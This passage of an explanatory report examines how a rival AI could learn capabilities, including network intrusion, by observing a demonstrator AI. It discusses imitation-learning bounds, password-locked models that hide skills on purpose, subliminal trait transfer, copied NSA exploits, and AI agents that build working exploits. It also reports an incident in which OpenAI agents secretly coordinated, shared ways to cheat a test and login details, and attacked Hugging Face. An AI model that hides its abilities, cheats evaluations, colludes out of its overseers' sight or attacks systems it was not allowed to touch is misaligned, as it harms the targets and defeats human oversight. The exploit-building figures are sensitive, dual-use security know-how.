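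LIMO reported that a model trained on its 817 examples averaged 72.8% across ten tests, while one trained on 114,000 examples from an earlier OpenThoughts collection averaged 58.3%. Given the later results, the gap probably reflects a weakness in the earlier collection more than an advantage of small ones. The AIME also measures small differences poorly, since each of its 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model trained on all 59,000 examples scored 3.3 points higher than one trained on their 1,000, but the true difference could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 20 points higher.

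### Models trained to hide a skill

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning each model on good answers, reducing the number of examples from a thousand to one. The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

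On tasks that required long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each correct answer was a single letter, which gave the model little to learn from. A recording of a break-in contains hundreds of commands, so it is much more like the long answers.

GPT-4 wrote the good answers in programming and mathematics, so a model can recover a skill by studying a different model's work. When the researchers locked one model's skills in both subjects, demonstrations in either subject also restored the other, even if each had its own password. A rival might therefore regain a dangerous skill from demonstrations of a harmless one, provided that it was holding back both for the same reason. Demonstrations in a subject that had never been locked did little to restore the locked skills.

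The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, recovered only part of the hidden skill, no matter how many the researchers used. One way for a demonstrator to limit the leakage is therefore to perform below its best, though a poor performance also deters less.

These experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than those of 2026. The hidden skills may also have been easier to elicit than abilities a model simply never uses, because the training that hid each skill also taught the model to use it whenever the password appeared. In a toy task, models that had hidden the skill from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to recover it. The experiments show that one example can suffice when the skill is fully present in the model.

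### How small errors grow over a long task

Exposure bias, in which one mistake by the student leads to several more, does the most damage in long tasks. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a task of T steps and a student that errs with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations that the teacher encounters. If each step can cost at most 1, then

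expected cost of the student ≤ expected cost of the teacher + T²ε

The square arises because the student has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

Suppose the break-in takes 100 commands and the student gets 1% of them wrong. T²ε is then 100² × 0.01 = 100, so the bound allows for all 100 steps to be wasted. A more exact figure requires an assumption about what a mistake does. If the first mistake ruins everything after it, the student has a 37% chance of finishing without one (0.99¹⁰⁰) and wastes 37 steps on average. If each mistake wastes only the step on which it occurs, the average is one. The table repeats the calculation for a shorter and a longer break-in, with the bound capped at the number of steps.

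| Steps | Chance of no mistake | Steps wasted if the first mistake is fatal | Steps wasted if each mistake costs one step | Ross and Bagnell's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 11 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 13% | 114 | 2 | 200 |

A rival with query access can do better by asking the teacher what to do in the situations its own mistakes create. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) developed a method for this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The student acts, the teacher supplies the right action for each situation the student reaches, and the student trains on everything collected so far before trying again. The extra loss is then roughly uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher could always get the break-in back on course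 within three steps, a student with the same 1% error rate would waste about 3 steps in 100.

A teacher can't help a student recover from some mistakes, such as a wrong command that locks the only account. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, the student's error grows with the square of the task's length under any method, even if the student can question the teacher.

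Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the penalty disappears under conditions that many real tasks might meet. Ross and Bagnell held the error rate per step fixed and made the task longer. Foster and colleagues ask instead how well a student does after n complete recordings. They assume that it chooses from a set Π of possible strategies which includes the teacher's own, and that it trains with the logarithmic loss, the same kind of loss that developers use for language models. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, the student's expected shortfall is then at most about

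R × log|Π| / n

where R is the highest score that a whole attempt can earn and |Π| is the number of strategies in the set. The length of the task does not appear. If a single strategy governs every step, a longer recording also gives the student more chances to tell that strategy from the others, and this cancels the extra chances to go wrong.

If a break-in is scored only as a success or a failure, R = 1 and the bound on the student's shortfall does not grow with the length of the task. If every step earns a point, R = T and the bound grows in proportion to the length. It grows with the square of the length if each step may need its own rule, unrelated to the others. The same can happen if the teacher acts partly at random and every step earns points, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, students did no worse on longer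 tasks. Results for text generation were broadly similar but less clear.

This is only partly bad news for the demonstrator, because the bound still depends on the number of recordings. With 1,000 possible strategies, log|Π| is 6.9. Leaving aside constant factors, 100 recordings would hold the shortfall to about 0.07, while the bound would guarantee nothing for a single recording. The bound may also explain why one demonstration was enough for the password-locked models. Such a model in effect has two strategies, a strong one and a weak one, and the demonstration only has to indicate which to use. A rival that must learn the skill from nothing has far more strategies to choose from. The comparison is loose, since the theorem doesn't account for what a model learned in earlier training, but it fits the difference between the two Qwen models in the LIMO experiment.

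### When the hard part is finding a path that works

A single recording is most useful to a rival when success is rare and easy to recognise. Suppose the break-in depends on six correct choices in a row, each from 20 options, and the rival learns nothing until all six are right. A rival choosing at random would succeed about once in 64 million attempts. The recording provides the first success that reinforcement learning needs, and the rival can then practise variations of it.

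Greenblatt and colleagues observed the same obstacle when they tried to unlock their models by reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming but worked much less well in mathematics. There, the locked model had learned to imitate a weak model that hardly ever solved a problem, so there was almost nothing to reward. Adding mediocre demonstrations often brought the models to a high score sooner.

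In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind used a live demonstrator and placed agents in a simulated landscape where they had to visit a set of spheres in a secret order. Agents gained a point for each correct sphere and lost a point for each wrong one. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order is right one time in twelve. Agents that trained alone never scored, because they learned to avoid the spheres.

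Other agents trained alongside a scripted expert that came and went at random. They first learned to follow the expert, then to remember its route and repeat it after the expert had gone. They could do this in landscapes they had never seen, and with a human as the expert, without further training, because they kept the route in memory instead of adjusting the numbers that make up the model. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of DeepMind's research, describes the agents as learning new behaviours from a single human demonstration.

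In a simpler version with four spheres, the agents eventually stopped depending on the expert. They worked out the order by experiment and then followed it more efficiently than the expert did. Agents that never had an expert to follow did not learn to do this.

In each landscape, the expert revealed only the order of the spheres. The agents already knew how to move and avoid obstacles, and they had learned to imitate over a long training run. A rival AI that copied a break-in from one viewing would probably also have trained at length beforehand, either by practicing on its own networks or by learning from other systems' recordings.

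Such practice can also make up for what the demonstrator hides. Pathak, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2018), in *Zero-Shot Visual Imitation*, let robots explore on their own and then showed them a sequence of images of a task. The robots never saw which actions had produced the images, but they used the sequence to manipulate a rope and to find their way around unfamiliar offices. They could follow the images as a series of goals because they had learned from exploring how to reach such goals. Concealing commands might therefore protect little if a rival that has practised enough can still see the state of the network after each one.

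### Rivals built from the same model

How much a display leaks may also depend on how closely the two AI systems are related. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers, which never mentioned owls, came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through innocent-looking data, and traits passed through computer code and reasoning traces as well as numbers. The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared the same base model (the model developers start from before fine-tuning) or a very close match to it.

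The same team also ran a small test with a skill instead of a preference. They trained a student image-recognition network to match some of a teacher network's outputs on pictures of random noise. Those outputs had nothing to do with digits, and the student never saw a digit in training, but it identified more than half of the handwritten digits in a standard test, where guessing would get a tenth. This too worked only when both networks had started from the same set of numbers. One explanation is that, when they start out the same, imitating any of the teacher's outputs shifts the student's numbers in the direction the teacher's had already moved, so the student also picks up other things the teacher had learned.

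These results call for some caution. Nature Asia, summarising the version published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and the traits they tested simplistic. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that other researchers have found the effect in one of Google's Gemma models, but it attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it leaves the model's original numbers alone and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, a rival that retrained its whole model might inherit much less. This is hard to settle for the GPT models in which the effect is most reliable, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

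The password experiments offer separate evidence that a model learns well from a related model's demonstrations. When the locked models trained on answers from a strong model built on the same base, they came very close to their full hidden performance on every task. With reference answers from elsewhere, they fell well short at explaining faults in code. The related model's explanations may have been better, so the shared base isn't the only possible cause. But Greenblatt and colleagues also found that demonstrations work less well when a model cannot imitate them closely, and a related model's answers are probably easier to imitate.

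Two rival AI systems could easily share a base model, since many developers fine-tune the same open-weight models. In that case, each might learn more from the other's demonstrations than a system with a different base model would, possibly including things the demonstrations weren't meant to show. Nobody has yet tested this with a complex skill such as breaking into a network.

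## Copying a tactic or an exploit after seeing it used

To learn the general skill of breaking into networks, a rival needs many recordings or a model that almost has the skill already, but it may need neither to copy a particular break-in it watched. An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to gain unauthorised access or control, and it often consists of a short program or a particular series of inputs. If the recording contains the program or inputs, the rival can store them, work out why they succeed and use them on other machines with the same flaw.

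The rival's developers can do this without training their model again. They can put the recording, or notes on it, into the text the model reads before a task, and the model can act on it immediately.

The rival also gains less by copying one exploit than by learning the general skill, which would let it attack networks unlike any the demonstrator had attacked. The exploit works only on machines that have the flaw it targets, and only until their owners fix it.

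### Two American tools in Chinese hands

The best-documented cases of copied exploits involve the Equation Group, a hacking team that researchers believe is a unit of the NSA. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that it said came from the Equation Group, and it released a large final batch in April 2017. Two groups linked to China were using versions of these tools before the Shadow Brokers published them, so both groups must have obtained them another way.

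Buckeye is an espionage group that has been active since at least 2009. The security company Symantec's 2019 report, *Buckeye*, dates the group's first known use of an Equation Group tool to 31 March 2016. That day, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with an exploit tool and installed a variant of an Equation Group back door, a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a machine. An hour later, it used the same exploit tool against an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers published the back door a year after these attacks.

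Symantec suggests as "one possibility" that Buckeye observed an Equation Group attack, captured the network traffic and built its own version of the tools from it. Symantec bases this on the timing of the attacks and how the tools were made. It considers two other explanations less likely, a poorly secured Equation Group server and a leak by an insider. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's software for managing its tools, which suggests that it had obtained only a few of them. This seems to fit capture from traffic better than theft of a whole collection, but it doesn't prove either.

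Other accounts of the case differ in how confidently they state the explanation. Scoop's *Buckeye attack group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers leak*, which carries Symantec's press release, states as fact that the group recovered tools that others had used against it. CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team of the EU institutions, wrote in a memo that nobody knows how the group obtained the tool, which is closer to what Symantec's evidence supports.

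Buckeye had to add something of its own to whatever it captured. The exploit needed two Windows flaws to work, and one of the two that Buckeye used appears in none of the published Equation Group tools and was not yet known to Microsoft. By September 2016, the group had improved the exploit to work on a wider range of machines. A less expert rival might have captured the same traffic and been unable to use it.

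The evidence of copying is much stronger for Jian, a tool that APT31, another group linked to China, used to take full control of Windows machines it had already entered. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) describes how the security company Check Point traced the tool by searching for other programs that contained an unusual table of settings from its code. The search returned Equation Group tools from 2013, which the Shadow Brokers had published in 2017. Jian also had room for many details about the machine it ran on but used only three of them, as one would expect if somebody had copied the code from a larger collection of tools.

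The core of Jian dates from October 2014, more than two years before the Shadow Brokers published the original exploit. Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the Equation Group's files, whereas Buckeye may have had only traces in network traffic.

No one has proved how APT31 got the files. Check Point's *Jian*, a shorter account of the same research, lists three hypotheses. APT31 may have captured them during an American operation against a Chinese target, or during one against a third party whose network APT31 was also watching. Or it may have taken them while attacking the Equation Group's own infrastructure. The last would be theft rather than capability leakage, because APT31 would have obtained the tool without seeing it in use.

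If either group did capture its tool during an attack, it did so even though the Equation Group was trying to stay hidden. A demonstrator that wants its rival to watch would let that rival see much more.

### What it costs an AI to rebuild an exploit

Buckeye and APT31 had skilled staff, and this kind of work is slow even for experts. A team drawing on 43 experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, almost ten hours each. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites that effort as a reason to automate the work.

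The CVE-Genie system starts with an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. It divides the work among several AI agents, which are models that can run commands and use other software. One agent summarises the public information about the flaw. Others install the vulnerable version of the program, write an exploit and write a test of whether the exploit works. Separate critics review each stage and send faulty work back.

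The team ran CVE-Genie up to three times on each of 841 flaws. All of them became public between June 2024 and May 2025, after the training cutoff of the system's OpenAI models. CVE-Genie reproduced 428, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. For 231 of the 428, the public notices contained no example of an attack.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents less information. Software makers usually distribute repairs as compiled code, which lacks the names and comments that help people read a program and contains only machine instructions. Each of the 100 tasks contained compiled versions of a real program from before and after a repair, with no description of the flaw. The agent had to compare the two versions, find the flaw and use it to read a secret from a running copy of the unrepaired one.

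| System | What it received | Flaws | Working exploits | Average cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Genie (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) | Source code, with whatever the public record contained | 841 | 428 (51%) | $2.77 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6) | Compiled program before and after the repair | 100 | 20 (20%) | $28.11 |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | The same | 100 | 6 (6%) | $14.90 |
| Kimi Code (Kimi K3) | The same | 100 | 0 | $38.34 |

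The two studies defined success differently. Ullah and colleagues counted an exploit as successful if it triggered the flaw, even if the program only crashed. By a similar standard, GPT-5.6 succeeded on 88 of its 100 tasks. Reading the secret was much harder, because the agent had to turn a crash into control over what the program did next. Including failed attempts, each working exploit from GPT-5.6 cost about $140. Wijayadi and colleagues ran their main tests with the models' safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would probably achieve less.

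Seeing the repaired version appears to have helped. On a subset of 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 built five exploits when it had both versions and two when it had only the flawed one. In one task, the repaired program recalculated a memory address that the flawed program left out of date, and this difference led the agent to the flaw. When the agent had only the flawed version, its search stayed broad.

None of these agents watched an attack, which provides different evidence from a written description or a repair. People write public notices to help others understand a flaw, and a repair usually changes the faulty code itself. A recording of a break-in comes with no explanation, and the part that matters may be encrypted or hard to find among ordinary traffic. But it contains a complete, successful attack, which the agents in both studies usually had to produce themselves.

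One of the smaller tests of CVE-Genie bears indirectly on this difference. The team took 15 flaws that the system could reliably reproduce and removed some of the information about them. CVE-Genie reproduced 10 when it had an example of an attack but not the repair, 11 when it had the repair but no security notice or published example, and 9 when it had only a short description. Fifteen cases are too few to show which kind of information helps most. CVE-Genie also couldn't process images or video, so it couldn't have used a recording of the demonstrator's screen. Neither study tested whether an AI can rebuild an exploit from a captured attack as cheaply as from a public notice, so the claim that it can is only an inference.

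### What happens when the flaw is repaired

A defender who sees an exploit in use can also find the flaw behind it and report it to the software's maker, which then releases a patch to fix it. After that, a copy of the exploit works only on machines without the patch.

This happened to Jian when the computer incident team at Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer, caught the tool and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017. The patch also stopped the American original, since both tools relied on the same flaw. A demonstrator can therefore lose an exploit when a rival uses a leaked copy carelessly.

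Patches take effect slowly, however. According to Wijayadi and colleagues, even critical systems can remain unpatched for months or years after a patch becomes available. Almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic, 3% of secure sites among the million most popular websites were still vulnerable. In March 2017, Microsoft patched one of the two flaws that Buckeye's exploit tool used, but Symantec found the tool in use until at least September 2018, presumably against machines that still lacked the patch.

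The faster a rival can rebuild an exploit, the more unpatched machines it will find. Suppose, for illustration, that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. A rival that needs 60 days would find a quarter of the machines still open to attack. GPT-5.6 spent an average of about two hours on each task, and a rival that fast would find nearly all of them open. But it may need several attempts. In repeated runs on 20 tasks, the model succeeded on 12% with one attempt and on 25% with three.

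Copying an exploit quickly does not help against a target that patched its machines before the display. The demonstrator knows which flaw it is about to use, so it can repair its own network first, and the rival can repair its own right after watching. The remaining targets are third parties, who may not know about the display. Buckeye used its copy in Hong Kong and Belgium in 2016, and between June and September 2017 somebody used the same exploit tool in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. Buckeye apparently stopped operating in mid-2017, and Symantec does not know who used the group's tools after that. Each further use gives somebody else a chance to copy the method, a danger raised in Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

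General protections can also make an exploit useless before anyone patches the flaw. Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited and rebuilt them with standard protections against this kind of attack. The model then succeeded against only two, although some of the drop came from chance and from technical failures in the test. An exploit that works on the demonstrator's test network might likewise fail on a well-protected one.

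A copier can sometimes find a more useful flaw than the one it was shown. In four of the 26 successful runs across all the agents, GPT-5.6 rejected the patched flaw as of little use to an attacker and found a better one in the same older version of the program. The records don't show whether the patch led it to the second flaw. If displaying an exploit can lead a rival to other flaws, patching the one displayed would not remove everything the rival had gained.

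### Turning recorded actions into written skills

Patching a flaw doesn't stop a rival from copying a tactic, which is a way of choosing or ordering actions that doesn't depend on any one flaw. In the break-in case, the demonstrator might prepare a second route before trying the first, so that it loses little time if the first fails. A rival could describe this tactic in one sentence and use it against any network.

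Developers already give AI agents written advice of this kind, which they call a skill. In this sense, which is narrower than the one this report has used so far, a skill is a document of instructions, sometimes with small programs attached, that an agent reads before it starts a task. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), the main difficulty in extracting a skill from recorded actions is that a record shows how somebody solved one case, while the skill has to work for a class of cases.

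In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this by comparing many records at once. They had one of Alibaba's Qwen models attempt 200 spreadsheet problems and recorded each attempt. Other copies of the model then studied the records one at a time and proposed changes to a skill document. For failed attempts, these copies could compare the result with the correct answer and test a possible fix. Finally, the model merged the proposals into one document, favouring advice that came up in many records over advice that came up once.

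The team tested the finished skill on problems not used to create it, and applied the same method to scanned documents and competition mathematics. The table gives results for the larger of the team's two Qwen models, with 122 billion parameters, using skills drawn from its own successes and failures.

| Task | Starting point | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | A skill written by people | 48.3% | 69.8% |
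| Editing spreadsheets | A skill that the model wrote without any records | 26.2% | 40.2% |
| Answering questions about scanned documents | No skill | 70.3% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2026 | No skill | 90.4% | 89.2% |

The gains were large for tasks that required getting many small procedures right. In mathematics, where the model was already strong, the effects were small and mixed. The skill lowered the AIME score by 1.2 points but raised the score from 91% to 94% on new problems from the collection that supplied the records.

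Skills also passed from one model to another. A skill drawn from the failures of a smaller Qwen model raised the larger one's score on questions about tables from 23.7% to 81.4%, although none of the records had involved such questions. The same skill lowered one of the larger model's scores for editing spreadsheets by 7.7 points. A skill drawn from the records of Google's Gemma also helped a Qwen model. Written advice, unlike the hidden preferences in the owl experiment, can therefore help a rival whose model does not share a base with the demonstrator's.

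A single display would give a rival much less to work from than Ni and colleagues had, with 200 records for spreadsheets, 400 for mathematics and 50 for scanned documents. Their records included the model's reasoning, which a demonstrator would probably hide, as well as its failures. When the team used the smaller model's records to improve the human-written spreadsheet skill, the failures raised the larger model's score by 16.7 points and the successes by only 2.2. In other comparisons, the successes were at least as useful as the failures.

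A skill extracted from recordings can be readable without being useful. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) describes a method that cut recordings of actions in graphical interfaces wherever the actions changed sharply, then turned the pieces into named routines. People could understand the routines, but when the researchers trained models to combine them, several versions did worse than a simple rule that always picked the most common routine. The researchers attribute this partly to their method, which ignored the order of actions within each piece. A tactic may depend mostly on that order, so a rival that summarised a recording this way could lose the part worth copying.

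AI agents have also adopted one another's techniques outside experiments of this kind, though as collaborators. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation METR, found that the agents used most of the messages to share ways to cheat on the test. One agent handed its unfinished research to a newcomer, which then organised hundreds of others to take it further. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that the agents also shared tools and login details. METR concluded that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone.

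The incident shows that AI agents can use each other's methods within hours, without further training. But these agents shared a goal, explained their methods and answered each other's questions. A rival watching a demonstration would have to work out the purpose of each step for itself.

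## What watching cannot teach

A rival can work out the purpose of each step only if the display shows the steps. Some displays show only results, and for certain abilities a rival can't learn from the results how to produce more, no matter how many it collects.

### Abilities that examples do not reveal

Suppose the demonstrator leaves networks alone and offers to factor large numbers, which means finding the primes that multiply to give them. The rival sends 8,633 and receives 89 and 97. It then sends a 600-digit number and receives two 300-digit primes. The rival can multiply them to confirm the answer, so it can't dismiss the display as a trick. No publicly known method factors numbers of that size on ordinary computers in a useful amount of time, and the display is threatening because much of the encryption on the internet relies on this.

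Watching an AI factor large numbers teaches a rival very little about how to do it. Anyone can multiply two primes, so the rival could already have made millions of examples of numbers paired with their factors. If such examples were enough to teach factoring, the rival would not have needed the demonstrator. The rival does learn that factoring such numbers is possible. If the demonstrator answers every request, the rival can also have it factor numbers that protect a third party's secrets, but only while the demonstrator keeps answering.

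Kearns and Valiant (1994) proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that an efficient method for learning certain simple kinds of function from examples would crack several well-known encryption systems. These functions include Boolean formulae, which combine true-or-false inputs using "and", "or" and "not". The proof builds on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can easily decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore produce endless pairs of original and encrypted messages. If the eavesdropper could learn from these pairs how to decrypt new messages, the encryption would be useless. The proof holds whatever form the learner uses to store what it has learned, so it covers neural networks too.

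A rival with query access can choose its examples, but Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986) that this does not always help. They constructed pseudorandom functions, which are quick to compute with a short secret key but whose outputs look random to anyone without it.

The construction needs a generator that stretches a random string of k bits (zeros and ones) into 2k bits that no efficient test can tell from random ones. To compute the output for an input, the key holder stretches the key and keeps the left half if the input's first bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then stretches that half, uses the second bit to choose again, and repeats this for each remaining bit. With a 100-bit key and 100-bit inputs, this takes 100 steps, but there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs. A rival can ask for the outputs of any inputs it likes and still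 can't predict the output for an untried input noticeably better than by guessing.

In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1995), Angluin and Kharitonov combined the two lines of work. They showed that Boolean formulae cannot be learned efficiently even when the learner chooses the questions, assuming that certain problems, such as factoring some kinds of large number, are hard.

All these results depend on assumptions of that kind, which nobody has proved, although everyday encryption relies on them. If the assumptions hold, an AI could show some abilities without giving a rival any practical way to learn them. The results do not show that breaking into networks is one of those abilities. The proofs rule out a method that learns every function in a class, and the functions that defeat the learner each hide a random secret. Most of what an AI model can do does not depend on such a secret.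 The AI giving the demonstration learned its skill from data or practice, so a machine can learn that skill from some source, although a demonstration may not contain the information needed.

The proofs also assume that the rival sees only inputs and outputs. With a pseudorandom function, if the rival saw the string that the key holder kept after the first step of computing an output, it could compute the outputs for half of all inputs by itself. A recorded break-in similarly exposes its intermediate steps, so it lacks the protection that factoring offers.

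### Results that need a new search each time

An AI can also produce an impressive result by trying many possibilities and keeping the one that works. Suppose the demonstrator's AI looks for an exploit in an unfamiliar program, each attempt costs $5 in computation, and one attempt in 200 succeeds. An exploit then costs the demonstrator $1,000 on average, and it shows only the attempt that worked. The rival can copy that exploit for almost nothing, but it has to pay for its own search to find one in a different program. If its AI succeeds only once in 2,000 attempts, that search costs $10,000 on average.

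The rival's budget matters as much as what it saw. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) note in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that running a language model typically costs significantly more than its initial training. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. A company with MiniMax's or Zhipu's budget could copy a model perfectly and still run far fewer searches with it.

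Searches can become cheaper, though, because developers can train a model on what earlier searches found. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes how DeepSeek and others do this with their own models. They train a model by reinforcement learning, collect its answers, and fine-tune the original model on them to give the next round of reinforcement learning a better start. A rival could likewise fine-tune its own model on the demonstrator's successes. If this raised the model's success rate to one in 50, the rival's cost per exploit would fall from $10,000 to $250. But the rival would need many successes to train on, and a single demonstration provides only one.

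### Students that cannot keep up

Even a rival with plenty of examples may have a model too weak to use them. Researchers have often observed a capacity gap, in which improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues, working at Apple, studied it using teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They trained the students to match the teachers' next-token probabilities, then fitted a formula for the student's loss on ordinary web text:

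L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, so lower is better. N_S is the number of parameters in the student, D_S is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would have reached by training on text without a teacher.

Everything after L_T is the penalty for imperfect imitation. A larger student or a longer training run reduces it, but g rises as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's predictions are harder for the student to match. Suppose a student has a penalty of 0.1 with a teacher whose loss is 2.5, and a penalty of 0.4 with a better teacher whose loss is 2.3. The student's loss is then 2.6 with the first teacher and 2.7 with the second, so it learns more from the weaker one.

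*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the best size for a teacher depends on the size of the student. Busbridge and colleagues later found that the teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss, and that ordinary training always catches up with distillation, given enough data or computation. By this measure, copying saves effort for a rival but takes it no further than it could eventually have gone alone. However, the study measured how well students predicted web text, and the students learned from probabilities that companies usually hide from their competitors.

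Students that learn from text alone can also struggle with a strong teacher. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned students of many sizes on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison used either short reasoning traces or long ones full of second thoughts. Another used solutions from a teacher with either 3 billion or 72 billion parameters. The table gives the students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

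| Student (Qwen2.5) | Short solutions | Long traces | Smaller teacher | Larger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

In the LIMO experiments, hard problems and thorough solutions made the best examples, but the student had 32 billion parameters. For a much smaller student, elaborate reasoning might be worse training material than plain reasoning. A rival with query access can get around this by asking for simpler solutions. Li and colleagues raised the 3-billion-parameter student's average to 45.9 by mixing one long trace with every four short solutions.

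A 1.5-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size, so size does not fully explain the difficulty. Missing background knowledge may be part of it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a way for developers to check how well a particular solution suits their student before training on it. They show the student the first part of a correct solution and measure how often it can finish from there.

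Copying from a stronger model can even make a model less capable. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this happened to Qwen models fine-tuned on ordinary chat answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### What the outputs leave out

A rival that watches a demonstrator's model does not get its weights, the numbers set during training. It could get them only by stealing them or if the demonstrator released them. The rival may not need them, because different weights can produce similar behaviour. But with the original weights it could run the model at will and train it further, whereas a student model trained on the demonstrator's examples only approximates the behaviour in them.

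A rival may also lack the tools used in the demonstration. Suppose one command in the recorded break-in starts a scanning program that the demonstrator's developers wrote. A rival that learns to issue the same command will get an error message unless it has a similar program. The recording shows the scanner's output, which may help the rival build its own, but building it is a separate job from training on the recording.

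The outputs reveal even less about how the developers made the model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that imitation does not let a company improve directly on its competitor's design decisions, such as how it labels data. Choosing data and rescuing a failing training run also take tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and finished products don't contain. A rival may therefore copy this year's model without learning how to make next year's. It would then have to copy again, as Anthropic says MiniMax did.

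A rival can't get hardware by studying an AI's outputs. If the demonstrator broke into 1,000 networks at once by running 1,000 copies of its AI, a rival that had learned the skill perfectly but could run only 50 copies would need about 20 times as long to break into the same number.

### Copying style and copying reasoning

In early 2023, many people in the technology industry thought that imitation would soon erase the advantage of the best closed models. Developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and the team behind one of these models, Vicuna, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training their own imitators, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of varied conversations and answers from ChatGPT.

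Crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitators' as equal or better. But on standard tests of knowledge and programming, the imitators scored no better than before imitation training, and sometimes worse. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained imitator did too 81% of the time, compared with 13% before that training. One imitator explained a machine-learning method in confident, well-organised prose that was completely wrong.

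Narrow copying worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions test. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on the test from 20 to 27, while training on the varied conversations lowered it to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. A rival that only wants to break into networks is closer to the narrow case. A demonstrator trying to judge how much its rival has learned could also make the same mistake as the crowd workers, because a rival that has copied only an expert's manner can pass for an expert.

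The study's pessimism about copying general skills has not lasted. Its student models were weak by later standards and learned from ordinary chat answers. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) credits the change partly to models such as Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, whose long reasoning traces users could see. Developers could then train students on whole solutions, as DeepSeek did with R1's.

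Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, examined what students take from such traces. They had three distilled models answer questions from AIME and the science test GPQA, and split the answers into sentences. For each sentence, they calculated the probability that the teacher would have written it at that point and the probability that the student would have written it before distillation. If the teacher's probability was much higher, they attributed the sentence to the teacher. At a typical point in an answer, more than 70% of sentences were either attributed to the teacher or were ones that both the teacher and the original student might have written and that distillation had made more likely. The students had therefore not simply reverted to their earlier behavior on new questions.

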